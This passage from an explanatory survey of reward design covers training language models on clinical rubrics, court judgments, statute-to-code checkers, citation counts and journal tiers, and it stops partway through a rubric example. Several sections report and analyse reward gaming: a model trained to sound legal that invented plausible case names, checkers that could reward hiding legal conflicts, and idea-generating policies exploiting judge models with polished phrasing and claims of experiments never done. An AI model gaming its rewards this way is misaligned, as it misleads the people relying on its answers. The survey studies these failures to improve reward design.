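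For the 74-year-old, an answer might gain 8 points for recommending more of the drug that removes excess fluid, 5 for rechecking the kidneys the next day and 3 for explaining the plan clearly, and lose 6 for recommending a large volume of fluid. An answer that earns the 8 and the 5 but also recommends the fluid scores (8 + 5 − 6)/16 = 0.44, where 16 is the maximum number of points.

Nagar and colleagues excluded admissions followed by death or readmission within two years, so that the later record would show successful care. This exclusion makes the criteria more credible, but it doesn't show which of the care team's actions helped, or whether another treatment would have worked better. It also removes many of the sickest patients. If the 74-year-old was readmitted within thirty days, the policy would not train on this admission.

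On 7,927 test admissions, the final 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.9%, against 77.8% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for the model before training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 78.0%, and merging the trained model's parameters with those of the original added the rest. The lead over GPT-5 was larger on treatment questions (72.4% against 65.9%) than on diagnosis (66.9% against 64.2%). The final model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and Nagar and colleagues think the criteria encouraged it to list every clinical step.

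Four physicians checked this work. They considered 89.1% of the criteria relevant, and the judge model's marking matched theirs 76.7% of the time (κ = 0.42). In blinded comparisons, the two orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 in 85.6% of cases, while the two family physicians preferred it in 48.0%. The surgeons liked exhaustive answers, while the family physicians wanted fewer tests and the answer first. The physicians also found that the model sometimes suggested new drugs without accounting for existing prescriptions, and sometimes inferred an acute heart problem and recommended aggressive treatment.

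### Tests on patients

Most of these systems have been used only with simulated patients or stored records. The same is true of *ResidencyRL* (2026), whose reward combines accuracy, management, communication and safety. Clinicians who didn't know which model they were assessing preferred the trained agent to its base model, particularly for its thorough questioning. However, the paper describes the gap between simulation and practice as substantial.

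A public hospital has used CLR-voyance for more than six months to draft parts of patients' notes, which clinicians can accept or edit. Nagar and colleagues report that it helps draft thousands of notes a day, but they do not report an effect on patients' health.

Other diagnostic systems have been tested with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults chatted with a system called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients were highly satisfied. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone received better care. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested another system on people with real symptoms and compared its suggestions with those of three physicians who read the transcripts. The patients' own doctors did not see the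 results, so the study measured agreement with physicians and not benefit to patients.

Measuring whether a tool benefits patients requires a comparison group, and trials that include one are feasible. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a randomised trial covering nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial tested AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work during a visit. One clinician credits the tool with catching a baby's heart defect, though single cases can't show whether patients benefit on average. A randomised trial could also test a model trained with any of the rewards above.

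## Legal reasoning

Courts write down their rulings, so developers have an answer to train against for every case that reaches judgment. But predicting rulings is only part of a lawyer's work. A lawyer challenging a client's tax bill also has to find supporting cases and statutes, work out what tax the statute requires, and write a persuasive argument.

| Question | What can check the answer | What the check can miss |
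|---|---|---|
| Does the cited authority exist and support the point? | A legal database, then a reading of the passage | Whether a later court has overruled it |
| What does the statute yield on these facts? | A calculation from formal rules | A mistranslated rule, or a vague term such as "reasonable" |
| How will the court rule? | The ruling | Rulings that were wrong, and disputes that never reached one |
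| Which argument is better? | Only readers' opinions | Good arguments that readers fail to appreciate |

Winning a case is a poor test of a legal argument, because a side with strong evidence can win despite a weak argument. Developers therefore score legal writing using written criteria and AI models that act as graders.

### Checking citations

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model to sound like a lawyer by rewarding citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Many responses grew to the length limit, which may have cut off the answer.

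Sahoo and Shenk also extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a format check. The check required only that each party's name have at least three characters, so it accepted "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. They recommend rewarding only citations that appear in a case database.

A lookup catches invented cases, but rewarding each real citation encourages padding. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead reward the share of cited statutes that match real provisions, so an answer with one safe citation can score as high as an answer with five useful ones. A real case may also fail to support the point it is cited for. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the judgment, but a lawyer or a judge model has to read the passage to decide whether it supports the claim.

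### Rewarding a predicted judgment

Juris Policy Optimization, which Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *JPO*, trains models to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The policy extracts the important facts, picks the articles of law that apply, names the charge and predicts the sentence. Its reward is:

R = 0.75 × legal score + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

The legal score combines the format, the articles, the charge and the sentence. For articles, it multiplies the share of the policy's articles that are right by the share of the court's articles that the policy found. If the court applied one article and the policy cites that one and another, the score is ½ × 1 = 0.5. Charges work the same way. The score for the sentence is:

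e^(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual)

In one of the paper's examples, a man pushed a neighbour during an argument over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The court sentenced him to 12 months. The prediction was 10 months, which scores e^(−3 × 2/12) = 0.61.

This formula favours predicting short sentences because it divides the error by the length of the actual sentence. If 6 and 12 months are equally likely, predicting 6 earns 0.61 on average and predicting 12 earns 0.52.

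The structure score checks that all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency score averages three comparisons with past cases:

- how probable the cited articles are, given the facts, according to a simple statistical model
- whether the cited articles govern the charge, according to a table
- how common the predicted sentence is for that charge, relative to the most common one

None of the three comparisons uses the court's judgment in the case at hand. Suppose sentences for a crime average 12 months with a standard deviation of 6 months. A prediction of 24 months then scores 0.14 on the third comparison, even if the court imposed 24 months. The effect is small because this comparison accounts for a sixteenth of the total reward.

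Kang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on about 240,000 cases, with reasoning written by a larger model, and then reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model tested on about 20,000 other cases. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | Articles (F1) | Charge (F1) | Sentence score |
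|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.618 | 0.573 | 0.211 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.422 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.551 |

A model that missed every sentence by 20% would get a sentence score of 0.551. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning helped noticeably with sentences.

Rewarding the steps seems to have improved the predictions too. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the sentence score was 0.536 with the full reward and 0.481 without the consistency term. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on the quality of its reasoning predicted courts' final orders better than one trained only on those orders. A judge model computed both rewards. Hu and colleagues found that adding six extra rewards at once gave a slightly lower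 average score than rewarding the outcome alone (0.767 against 0.768), but using them one at a time, and dropping each when it stopped helping, gave 0.779.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depended on the right facts. In 500 cases, people with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. The trained model's answer changed in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Three legal experts, who didn't know which model they were rating, found its reasoning about the sentence satisfactory in 70% of cases, up from 47%.

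These were mostly simple cases, with one defendant and about one charge each, and the median sentence was seven months. The sentence score fell to 0.351 on cases with several defendants.

### Other rewards for legal answers

A right verdict can follow from useless reasoning. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, therefore scale the reward for a legal answer by how much the reasoning raised the model's confidence in it:

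r = correctness × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2g))

The gain g is how much the model's raw score for the answer, before conversion to a probability, changes when the model reads its own reasoning first. A right answer receives a reward of 0.5 if the reasoning changes nothing, 0.73 if g is 5 and 0.27 if g is −5. Scaling the reward this way raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on sentencing from 56.2% to 67.1%, but made almost no difference on calculating sums of money (79.4% against 79.8%). The formula has a potential loophole, because reasoning that merely repeats the answer could also raise the model's confidence in it.

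*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on multiple-choice law questions instead of judgments. The reward was 0.9 for the right option, 0.1 for the format and up to 0.2 for reasoning that a judge model considered legally valid. A right answer could therefore earn 1.0 even with bad reasoning, while a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3. The model's average over three legal tests rose from 46.6% to 48.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 50.4% with reinforcement learning. Reviewing and revising the model's answers before submission added another 2.8 points, more than either kind of training.

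Reinforcement learning produced worse results in *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to predict whether the Indian Supreme Court accepted an appeal and explain why. The model's explanations scored 0.19 for word overlap with those of human experts, compared with 0.50 for a supervised model and 0.32 for the same base model without legal training. The ReGal model also invented precedents. The paper doesn't report how often the predicted verdicts were right, so reinforcement learning may have harmed the explanations more than the predictions.

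Nigam and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor training settings and a reward model that did not capture the finer points of legal reasoning. The reward model was a classifier that estimated whether the predicted verdict was right. The data already contained the real verdicts, so a program could have compared the predictions with them directly and avoided the classifier's errors. Even then, the reward would not have covered the explanation.

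### Turning a statute into a program

Some legal questions have answers that follow from the statute, whatever a particular judge decides. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes training a language model to translate law into a formal language, with a reward from a program that checks the translation. The formal language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. A Catala program states a general rule and its exceptions. If one exception applies, it replaces the general rule. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap.

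Take this invented tax rule: "A person whose income exceeds 10,000 pays 20% of the excess. A person over 65 pays 15% of it instead. A blind person pays 10% of it instead."

| Person | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, income 30,000 | The general rule | 20% of 20,000 = 4,000 |
| Aged 70, income 30,000 | The exception for age | 15% of 20,000 = 3,000 |
| Aged 70 and blind, income 30,000 | Both exceptions | Conflict |
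| Aged 40, income 8,000 | Nothing | Gap |

The gap is easy to fill because the rule clearly means that this person owes nothing. The conflict is a real ambiguity, so someone has to decide which rate applies.

The checker first makes sure the program doesn't mix up different kinds of value, such as ages and sums of money. A solver then looks for any input that breaks a stated condition, such as "the tax is never negative", and can prove that none exists. Finally, the checker runs the program on worked examples from legal commentaries. Heydari and Leowald propose full marks for a program that passes everything, partial credit for one that passes the first check but fails a stated condition, and zero for one that fails the first check.

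| The policy's program | What the checker finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the person's age to the income | An age is not a sum of money | Zero |
| Leaves out the 10,000 threshold for paying tax | An income of 8,000 gives a tax of −400 | Partial |
| Charges people over 65 a rate of 5% | Nothing, unless a worked example includes such a person | Possibly full |
| Follows the rule and charges nothing below 10,000 | Nothing, if a lawyer has settled the conflict | Full |

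The checker could also help create training data. Once lawyers have confirmed that a program is right, the program can calculate the tax for any number of invented taxpayers, and a developer could use the results as an answer key. Models can already learn such calculations from ordinary training. On a test of calculations under a tax statute, Hu and colleagues reduced a small model's error from 8.093 to 3.949 with supervised fine-tuning and to 1.753 with reinforcement learning. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, however, had an error of 0.250.

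Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their system against others. They cite a study in which GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law into Catala had valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but a translation with valid syntax can still be wrong. There is better evidence that formal rules are useful to people, since Catala helped uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

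### Where the checker stops

Heydari and Leowald argue that a policy can't game this reward, because the checker never approves a program that it can't certify. But the checker certifies only that the program meets the stated conditions and passes the tests. A program that charges nobody any tax satisfies the condition "the tax is never negative", so only the worked examples in the tests can rule it out. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap between the law and its translation, and suggest adding more tests and having lawyers read the code beside the statute. A computer can generate thousands of test cases, but someone still has to determine the correct tax for each.

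If the checker penalises conflicts, a program that silently chooses 10% for blind people aged over 65 will score higher than one that reports the conflict. The reward would then train the policy to hide the question that most needs a lawyer's attention.

Vague terms are harder still. Suppose the tax rule also let people deduct "reasonable" travel costs from their income, and the 40-year-old spent 5,000 on travel. The tax is 3,000 if the spending was reasonable and 4,000 if it wasn't. The checker can guarantee that both calculations are correct and that the program prompts for a judgement on whether the spending was reasonable, but it can't make that judgement.

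Heydari and Leowald expect precedent to reduce this problem. If a court has ruled that a moped is a "vehicle" because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, a later court should treat a fast motor scooter the same way. Whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" would still be an open question, because the earlier court never considered its emergency role.

### Does predicting the court mean being right about the law?

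In his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as predictions of what the courts will do. He took the viewpoint of a bad man who cares nothing for morality and wants to know what the courts will do only so that he can avoid punishment. On this view, verdicts are the ground truth for legal judgements, and a model that predicted them perfectly would have nothing more to learn about the law.

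The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this theory can't explain what judges do. A judge deciding a case needs a reason to rule one way or the other, and a prediction of the judge's own ruling doesn't provide one. Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game.

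Hart also thought that legal rules do not settle every case. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and held that judges must use their discretion in such cases. On this view, the verdict in a clear case is a label that is usually right but can be wrong. In an unclear case, the law did not fully determine the answer before the ruling, so matching the verdict means predicting how a judge will use that discretion.

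Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, argued that even hard cases usually have right answers. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. For Dworkin, the right answer is the one that follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. Judges can miss it, and two dissented in *Riggs*. On this view, a verdict in a hard case is a fallible expert judgement on a question that has a right answer, but no later test will reveal that answer.

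The three theories treat problematic labels differently.

| Problem | Holmes | Hart | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts sentenced one group more harshly | The label is right for predicting those courts | The label is wrong if a clear rule forbids the difference | The label is wrong if the law's principles condemn the difference, even without a clear rule |
| An appeal reversed the verdict | Each ruling is right for predicting the court that made it | The appeal corrected an error, or used its discretion differently | The appeal is better evidence of the right answer, but not proof |
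| The parties settled | There is no ruling to predict | The law still has an answer if the rule is clear | The law still has an answer, but nobody recorded it |

No experiment can decide between these theories, but a developer can choose training labels according to the model's purpose. A client deciding whether to sue needs a prediction, so verdicts are the right labels. A judge who wants help with a ruling needs something else, because a model trained on verdicts would mostly reflect what judges already do. If judges followed the model's advice, later verdicts would also no longer be an independent check on it.

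### Biased, reversed and missing verdicts

Suppose courts have usually given one group 12 months for a crime and another group 15 months for the same crime. With the reward from Juris Policy Optimization, a policy that predicts 12 months for everyone scores only e^(−3 × 3/15) = 0.55 on the second group's sentences, so training pushes it to reproduce the difference. Removing group membership from the files may not help if an address or occupation reveals it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their public records may contain historical biases. As a partial check that needs no verdict, researchers could adapt the paper's test with edited facts by changing a fact that should not matter, such as the defendant's ethnicity, and seeing whether the predicted sentence changes.

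Appeals correct some labels, but only in cases that someone appeals. If 10 of 100 verdicts are wrong in law and the losing side successfully appeals half of them, five of the final rulings used as labels are still wrong. Higher courts can also overturn what looked like settled law. A US appeals court relied on an earlier ruling to hold that a dredge was not a "vessel", and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction* (2005). Developers therefore need to record the date and court level of each ruling, and decide whether the model should predict the trial court's ruling or the final one.

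Disputes that settle leave no ruling to learn from. This is another case of selective labels, like the missing outcomes for defendants whom a court never released. The settled disputes are probably not typical, because the two sides can settle more easily when both can see who would win. Suppose that, of 100 disputes, 60 clearly favour the claimant, 20 clearly favour the defendant and 20 are close. If 90% of the clear disputes and half of the close ones settle, 18 reach judgment. Ten of those 18 are close, compared with a fifth of all disputes. If claimants win half of the close cases, they win 61% of the judgments, although they would have won 70% if every dispute had gone to court. A model trained on those judgments could therefore underestimate a typical claimant's chances. Settlement amounts could serve as labels for what the two sides expected, but many settlements are confidential.

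## Learning the worth of ideas and information from past decisions

A developer can train a model to predict recorded professional decisions even when nothing establishes whether they were right. When two sides settle a lawsuit, for example, they record what they agreed to, but no one rules on who was right. Scientists choose which papers to cite, editors which manuscripts to accept, and investment analysts which reports to read. These choices are recorded too, but no later fact proves that a paper deserved its citations or that a report was worth reading.

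| Record | What a model learns to predict | What else affects the record |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of two papers other researchers cited more | Fashion, and the fame of the authors and the journal |
| Journal placement | How prestigious a journal published the study | How well the authors carried out the study, and which reviewers they got |
| Expert annotations | Which documents a firm's investors would call relevant | The firm's strategy and habits |

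A reward based on any of these records is verifiable, but only as a test of how well a model predicts people's decisions. It is much harder to test how far those decisions reflect the worth of an idea.

### Training a judge on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million papers from a public archive. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the older paper or the one from the busier field. One paper in each pair had to have at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap had to be at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example, was excluded because the gap is only 20%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

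The policy reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO compares eight answers to each pair. In one test case, the papers appeared a week apart in July 2025. One described an algorithm for training language models, and the other described a way of generating training data. The trained policy correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that such algorithms stay useful for longer.

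The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The judge saw each pair once in each order and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%. This scoring rule exaggerates some other gains. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 5.3% before training, far below chance, probably because it often chose the same position whichever paper was there. Some of its rise to 61.9% must come from learning to ignore the order.

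### From judging papers to proposing ideas

In the next stage, the judge supplies the reward for training another model. That model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight ideas for follow-up studies, each with its own title and abstract. A smaller trained judge, which scored 77.3% on the main test, compares every pair of ideas, for 28 comparisons in total. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea with five wins gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

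The judge's verdicts on the proposed ideas can't be checked against citations, as its verdicts on published papers could, because the ideas have none. The judge's opinion is itself the reward, as in training on human preferences, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The average reward would not show this, because the eight ideas share 28 wins, so their rewards always add up to 28/7 = 4 and average 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are.

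Tong and colleagues had three large language models vote on which of two ideas would attract more citations. Ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter policy beat those from its untrained version 81.5% of the time. On pairs of real papers, the models' votes matched the citation counts 84.4% of the time, but the abstracts of real papers describe finished studies and the policy's ideas do not.

Citation training accounted for only part of the improvement. When an untrained judge supplied the reward, the policy still won 73.0% of comparisons. An even match would be 50%, so 23.0 of the 31.5 points gained, almost three-quarters, required no citation data. The other 8.5 points reflect a difference in language models' opinions of the proposed studies, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge nobody has carried out.

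### Predicting a journal's tier

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) therefore labelled each article by the journal that published it. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal.

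Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,479 management research pitches and tested them on 120 newer ones, 30 from each tier. They also gave the test pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who rated the management pitches | Ratings that matched the journal's tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general-purpose AI models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, on average | 36.2% |
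| The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |

The fine-tuned model predicts journal placement better than editors' opinions of quality do, but that doesn't make it a better judge of ideas. The survey asked editors to rate the quality of each idea, and Gong and colleagues scored those ratings against the journal's tier. An editor who thought a top journal had published a dull idea would be marked wrong, even if that opinion was right. The pitches also left out the results and most of the execution, which help to decide where a study appears. The model was trained on thousands of examples of the tiers, whereas the editors saw none. Only about three editors rated each pitch, and the majority vote covers the 89 pitches without a tie.

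The general-purpose models had a similar problem. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. When sorting pitches into the four tiers, GPT-5.2 scored 31.0% and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 55.0%. Their scores were closer, at 78.7% and 84.3%, when they only had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model more about where the field draws the lines between tiers than about how to tell a stronger idea from a weaker one.

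### Why fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the management data. The policy wrote out its reasoning before naming a tier. The reward was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for anything else, and it was also 0 if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the final answer. The policy scored 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the four fine-tuned models, which learned only to name the tier.

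They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse, as psychologists have found with some human preferences. GPT-5.5 was also slightly less accurate with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%) across all eight fields.

The training set-up offers more ordinary explanations. Fine-tuning shows the model the right tier for every pitch, whereas a policy whose sampled answers are all wrong may get little or nothing to learn from. Gong and colleagues had to add hints for the pitches the policy found hardest. The partial credit also favours the middle tiers. Suppose the policy gives a pitch a 38% chance of being in the top tier, 32% for the next, 20% for the third and 10% for the lowest:

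expected reward for the top tier = 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.476

expected reward for the next tier = 0.32 + 0.3 × (0.38 + 0.20) = 0.494

The policy gets more reward for naming a tier that is less likely to be right, and the test gives no partial credit. The scoring also differed, because a fine-tuned model was scored on its most probable tier, while the reinforcement-learning score averaged eight sampled answers. A model that gives the right tier a probability of 60% scores 1 under the first method and 0.6 on average under the second.

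Reinforcement learning worked well for the citation judge, so the result may be specific to this reward and this amount of data. But when the label is a single word that is already known, fine-tuning takes less compute and seems sensible to try first.

### Learning what investors want to read

The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used labels that investors made specifically for the project. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six tasks. Three involve judging relevance, such as whether a senior investor would want to see a news article. In one example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland is not relevant, but an article about shares falling after a tariff threat is. The other three involve finding where the standard text in a document or email begins, or where the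 original analysis ends.

General-purpose models were about 50% accurate with simple instructions. Bridgewater's experts then wrote better instructions. For instance, they added a category for "relevant but uninteresting" because a small company's share offering is financial news but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that the investors wanted before relying on such a system.

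The first training labels came from outside workers who were not experts, and many were wrong. To save the experts' time, the team trained a model on these labels and sent the experts only the cases where the model's prediction differed from the label it was trained on. This method finds scattered mistakes but can miss consistent ones. If the outside workers had marked every small share offering as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen those cases.

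With GRPO, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 44.8% to 73.5%. Changes to the training recipe, including rotating between the six tasks and penalising the model for drifting from its best earlier version, raised this to 84.7%. The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general-purpose model, at about a fourteenth of the running cost.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that these figures come from the companies' own evaluation. Thinking Machines Lab also sells Tinker, the training service the team used. The report does not include the number of test documents or how often two investors agreed, so it is hard to tell how close 84.7% is to the highest score the labels allow.

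*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the hedge fund Bridgewater's version of the article, presents the work as a small part of building an "artificial investor". The labels record what Bridgewater's investors want to read, not whether reading it led to better investments. A label for investment results would be much noisier.

### One researcher's taste

Citations and journal tiers reflect the average judgement of many people, which a particular researcher may not share. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings and tested how often it ranked two ideas in the same order as that researcher. They did the same with ratings from three AI models.

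| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| An AI model's | 54.4% to 67.1% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The two people's ratings were nearly interchangeable, but the AI models' ratings were a poor substitute for either. Some of that gap may come from a difference in inputs, because the reward models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review.

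Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a person's taste from only 15 comparisons. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality. It starts with weights that represent a general preference, then adjusts them and adds a few rules for each researcher. Although two of the seven quantum researchers in the study made opposite choices on the same pairs, the personal adjustments raised the average test score only from 0.680 to 0.693, a difference of about one comparison in 70 (ten per researcher). Starting from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead gave 0.644.

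Neither study is large, but both suggest that a general model predicts most of a researcher's preferences, and that learning the rest takes far more than 15 comparisons.

### Fashion, prestige and past prejudice

One objection to all these models is that they learn what was popular, who was famous and whom the profession overlooked. The most evidence on this comes from the citation study's tests of its 30-billion-parameter judge on other kinds of pairs.

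| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, after the training data | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at an AI conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in the news and on social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

There is fairly strong evidence that the judge is not simply relying on prestige. Its input omits the authors' names. Tong and colleagues also built 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist from the same three months, and 245 pairs of papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points. A judge that had only learned to recognise famous laboratories by their subjects would have gained much less. But the labels may reflect prestige, since a paper in a famous journal gets more readers and therefore more citations.

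Fashion is harder to rule out. Reviewers, journalists and citing authors can all follow the same fashion, so a judge could do well on all their measures by learning fashion rather than worth. Testing it on papers from the following year doesn't solve this, because many fashions last longer than a year. Testing it on fields it wasn't trained on is more informative, since a fashionable topic in computer science is unlikely to be fashionable in pure mathematics. Training only on computer science raised the judge's accuracy by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 when it trained on all fields. The gain in biology amounts to nine more pairs judged correctly. For an older 32-billion-parameter model, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on all fields. Some of what the judge learns does carry over to other fields, but it could be a preference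 for clear abstracts and broad claims as well as for good ideas.

What models learn from journal tiers transfers less well to other fields. Models trained on management pitches averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% in the other seven fields, not far above the general-purpose models, while the best models trained in those fields scored from 55.0% to 85.5%. Some of what the models learn may be about topics. The lowest tier could include journals mainly from another subject, such as the tourism journals in the sociology list, so a model could learn to associate tourism with a low tier without judging any idea. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain their results because models score near chance before fine-tuning, but a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has had no chance to learn which cues go with which tier. The researchers did leave out the mismatched journals in additional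 checks.

They also trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, so it kept about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing (21.7 of 33.3 points). The older model also had fewer training examples, so the age of its training data may not explain the whole drop. It placed articles in the top tier about 50% too often, which suggests that journals' standards had risen.

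None of these controls removes a prejudice that the whole profession shared. Suppose editors have long published studies of African companies in lower-ranked journals than equally good studies of American ones. The pitch mentions the country, so a model would learn the prejudice, just as it would learn one from unequal prison sentences. Changing the country in the pitch could reveal this, as changing a defendant's ethnicity in a case file could, but only if someone thinks to test for it. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may also inherit a known bias towards incremental work over novel work, and there is no simple edit that would test for that.

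### When people write for the model

Researchers wrote the papers in these records for readers and editors. Once a model's score affects which papers get attention, researchers have a reason to write for the model. Suppose 60% of highly cited abstracts claim that the work applies broadly, compared with 30% of the others, and the two groups are equally large. A model that sees the claim can reasonably give the paper a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67% chance of being highly cited. If every abstract then includes the claim, each paper's true chance is 50%, but the model still gives 67%.

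Developers already train AI systems to write for such judges. Gu and colleagues used their reward models to train policies that propose ideas, and they expected the policies to learn to raise their scores with polished phrasing, repackaged old work and claims of experiments that nobody had done. Their system therefore rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and a separate model deducts points for faults such as unsupported claims or impractical plans. A policy trained without those deductions lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full system, as judged by the AI model whose preferences it had been trained to satisfy. One trained without the neutral rewriting lost 45 of 76, which could be chance. The two PhD researchers only slightly preferred the full system's ideas to those of the much older GPT-4.1, choosing them in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons.

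Human authors can't make thousands of attempts against a fixed judge, but they can share advice about what works. Some judges would be easy to influence. When Gong and colleagues shortened each pitch to 40–60 words, removing much of the theoretical framing, a small fine-tuned model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it probably relied less on framing that an author could easily change.

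Using the model also changes the records. Gong and colleagues propose that journals act quickly on the model's most confident predictions and leave the rest to people. Accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields in the most confident tenth of cases. The researchers also say the model will need regular retraining as standards change. But if journals reject papers based on its predictions, later placements will partly reflect those predictions, just as the New York physician caused the typhoid cases he predicted. An investment firm that filtered documents with a model would end up with selective labels, because no investor would read the documents it filtered out.

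A journal could keep some of its records free of the model's influence by having editors decide on a random sample of submissions without seeing the model's score. A journal that receives 2,000 submissions a year and samples 10% of them would collect 200 such decisions annually. That is enough to notice if the model has become much less accurate, but it would take 22 years to collect as many examples as the management models were trained on.

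## Scoring against written criteria when there is no outcome

Suppose the 74-year-old goes home with tablets for heart failure. A week later, the patient has gained two kilograms in three days, can't breathe lying flat, and asks an AI system what to do. No test result shows whether the reply is good, and there are no past decisions on such replies to learn from. But physicians can write down what a good reply should contain as a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and a developer can train on it.

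### From criteria to a reward

Experts or a language model write a rubric for each prompt. A judge model reads the policy's answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = (weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

The example below uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for four kinds of criterion: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

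| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get medical help today | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that rapid weight gain can mean fluid is building up | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
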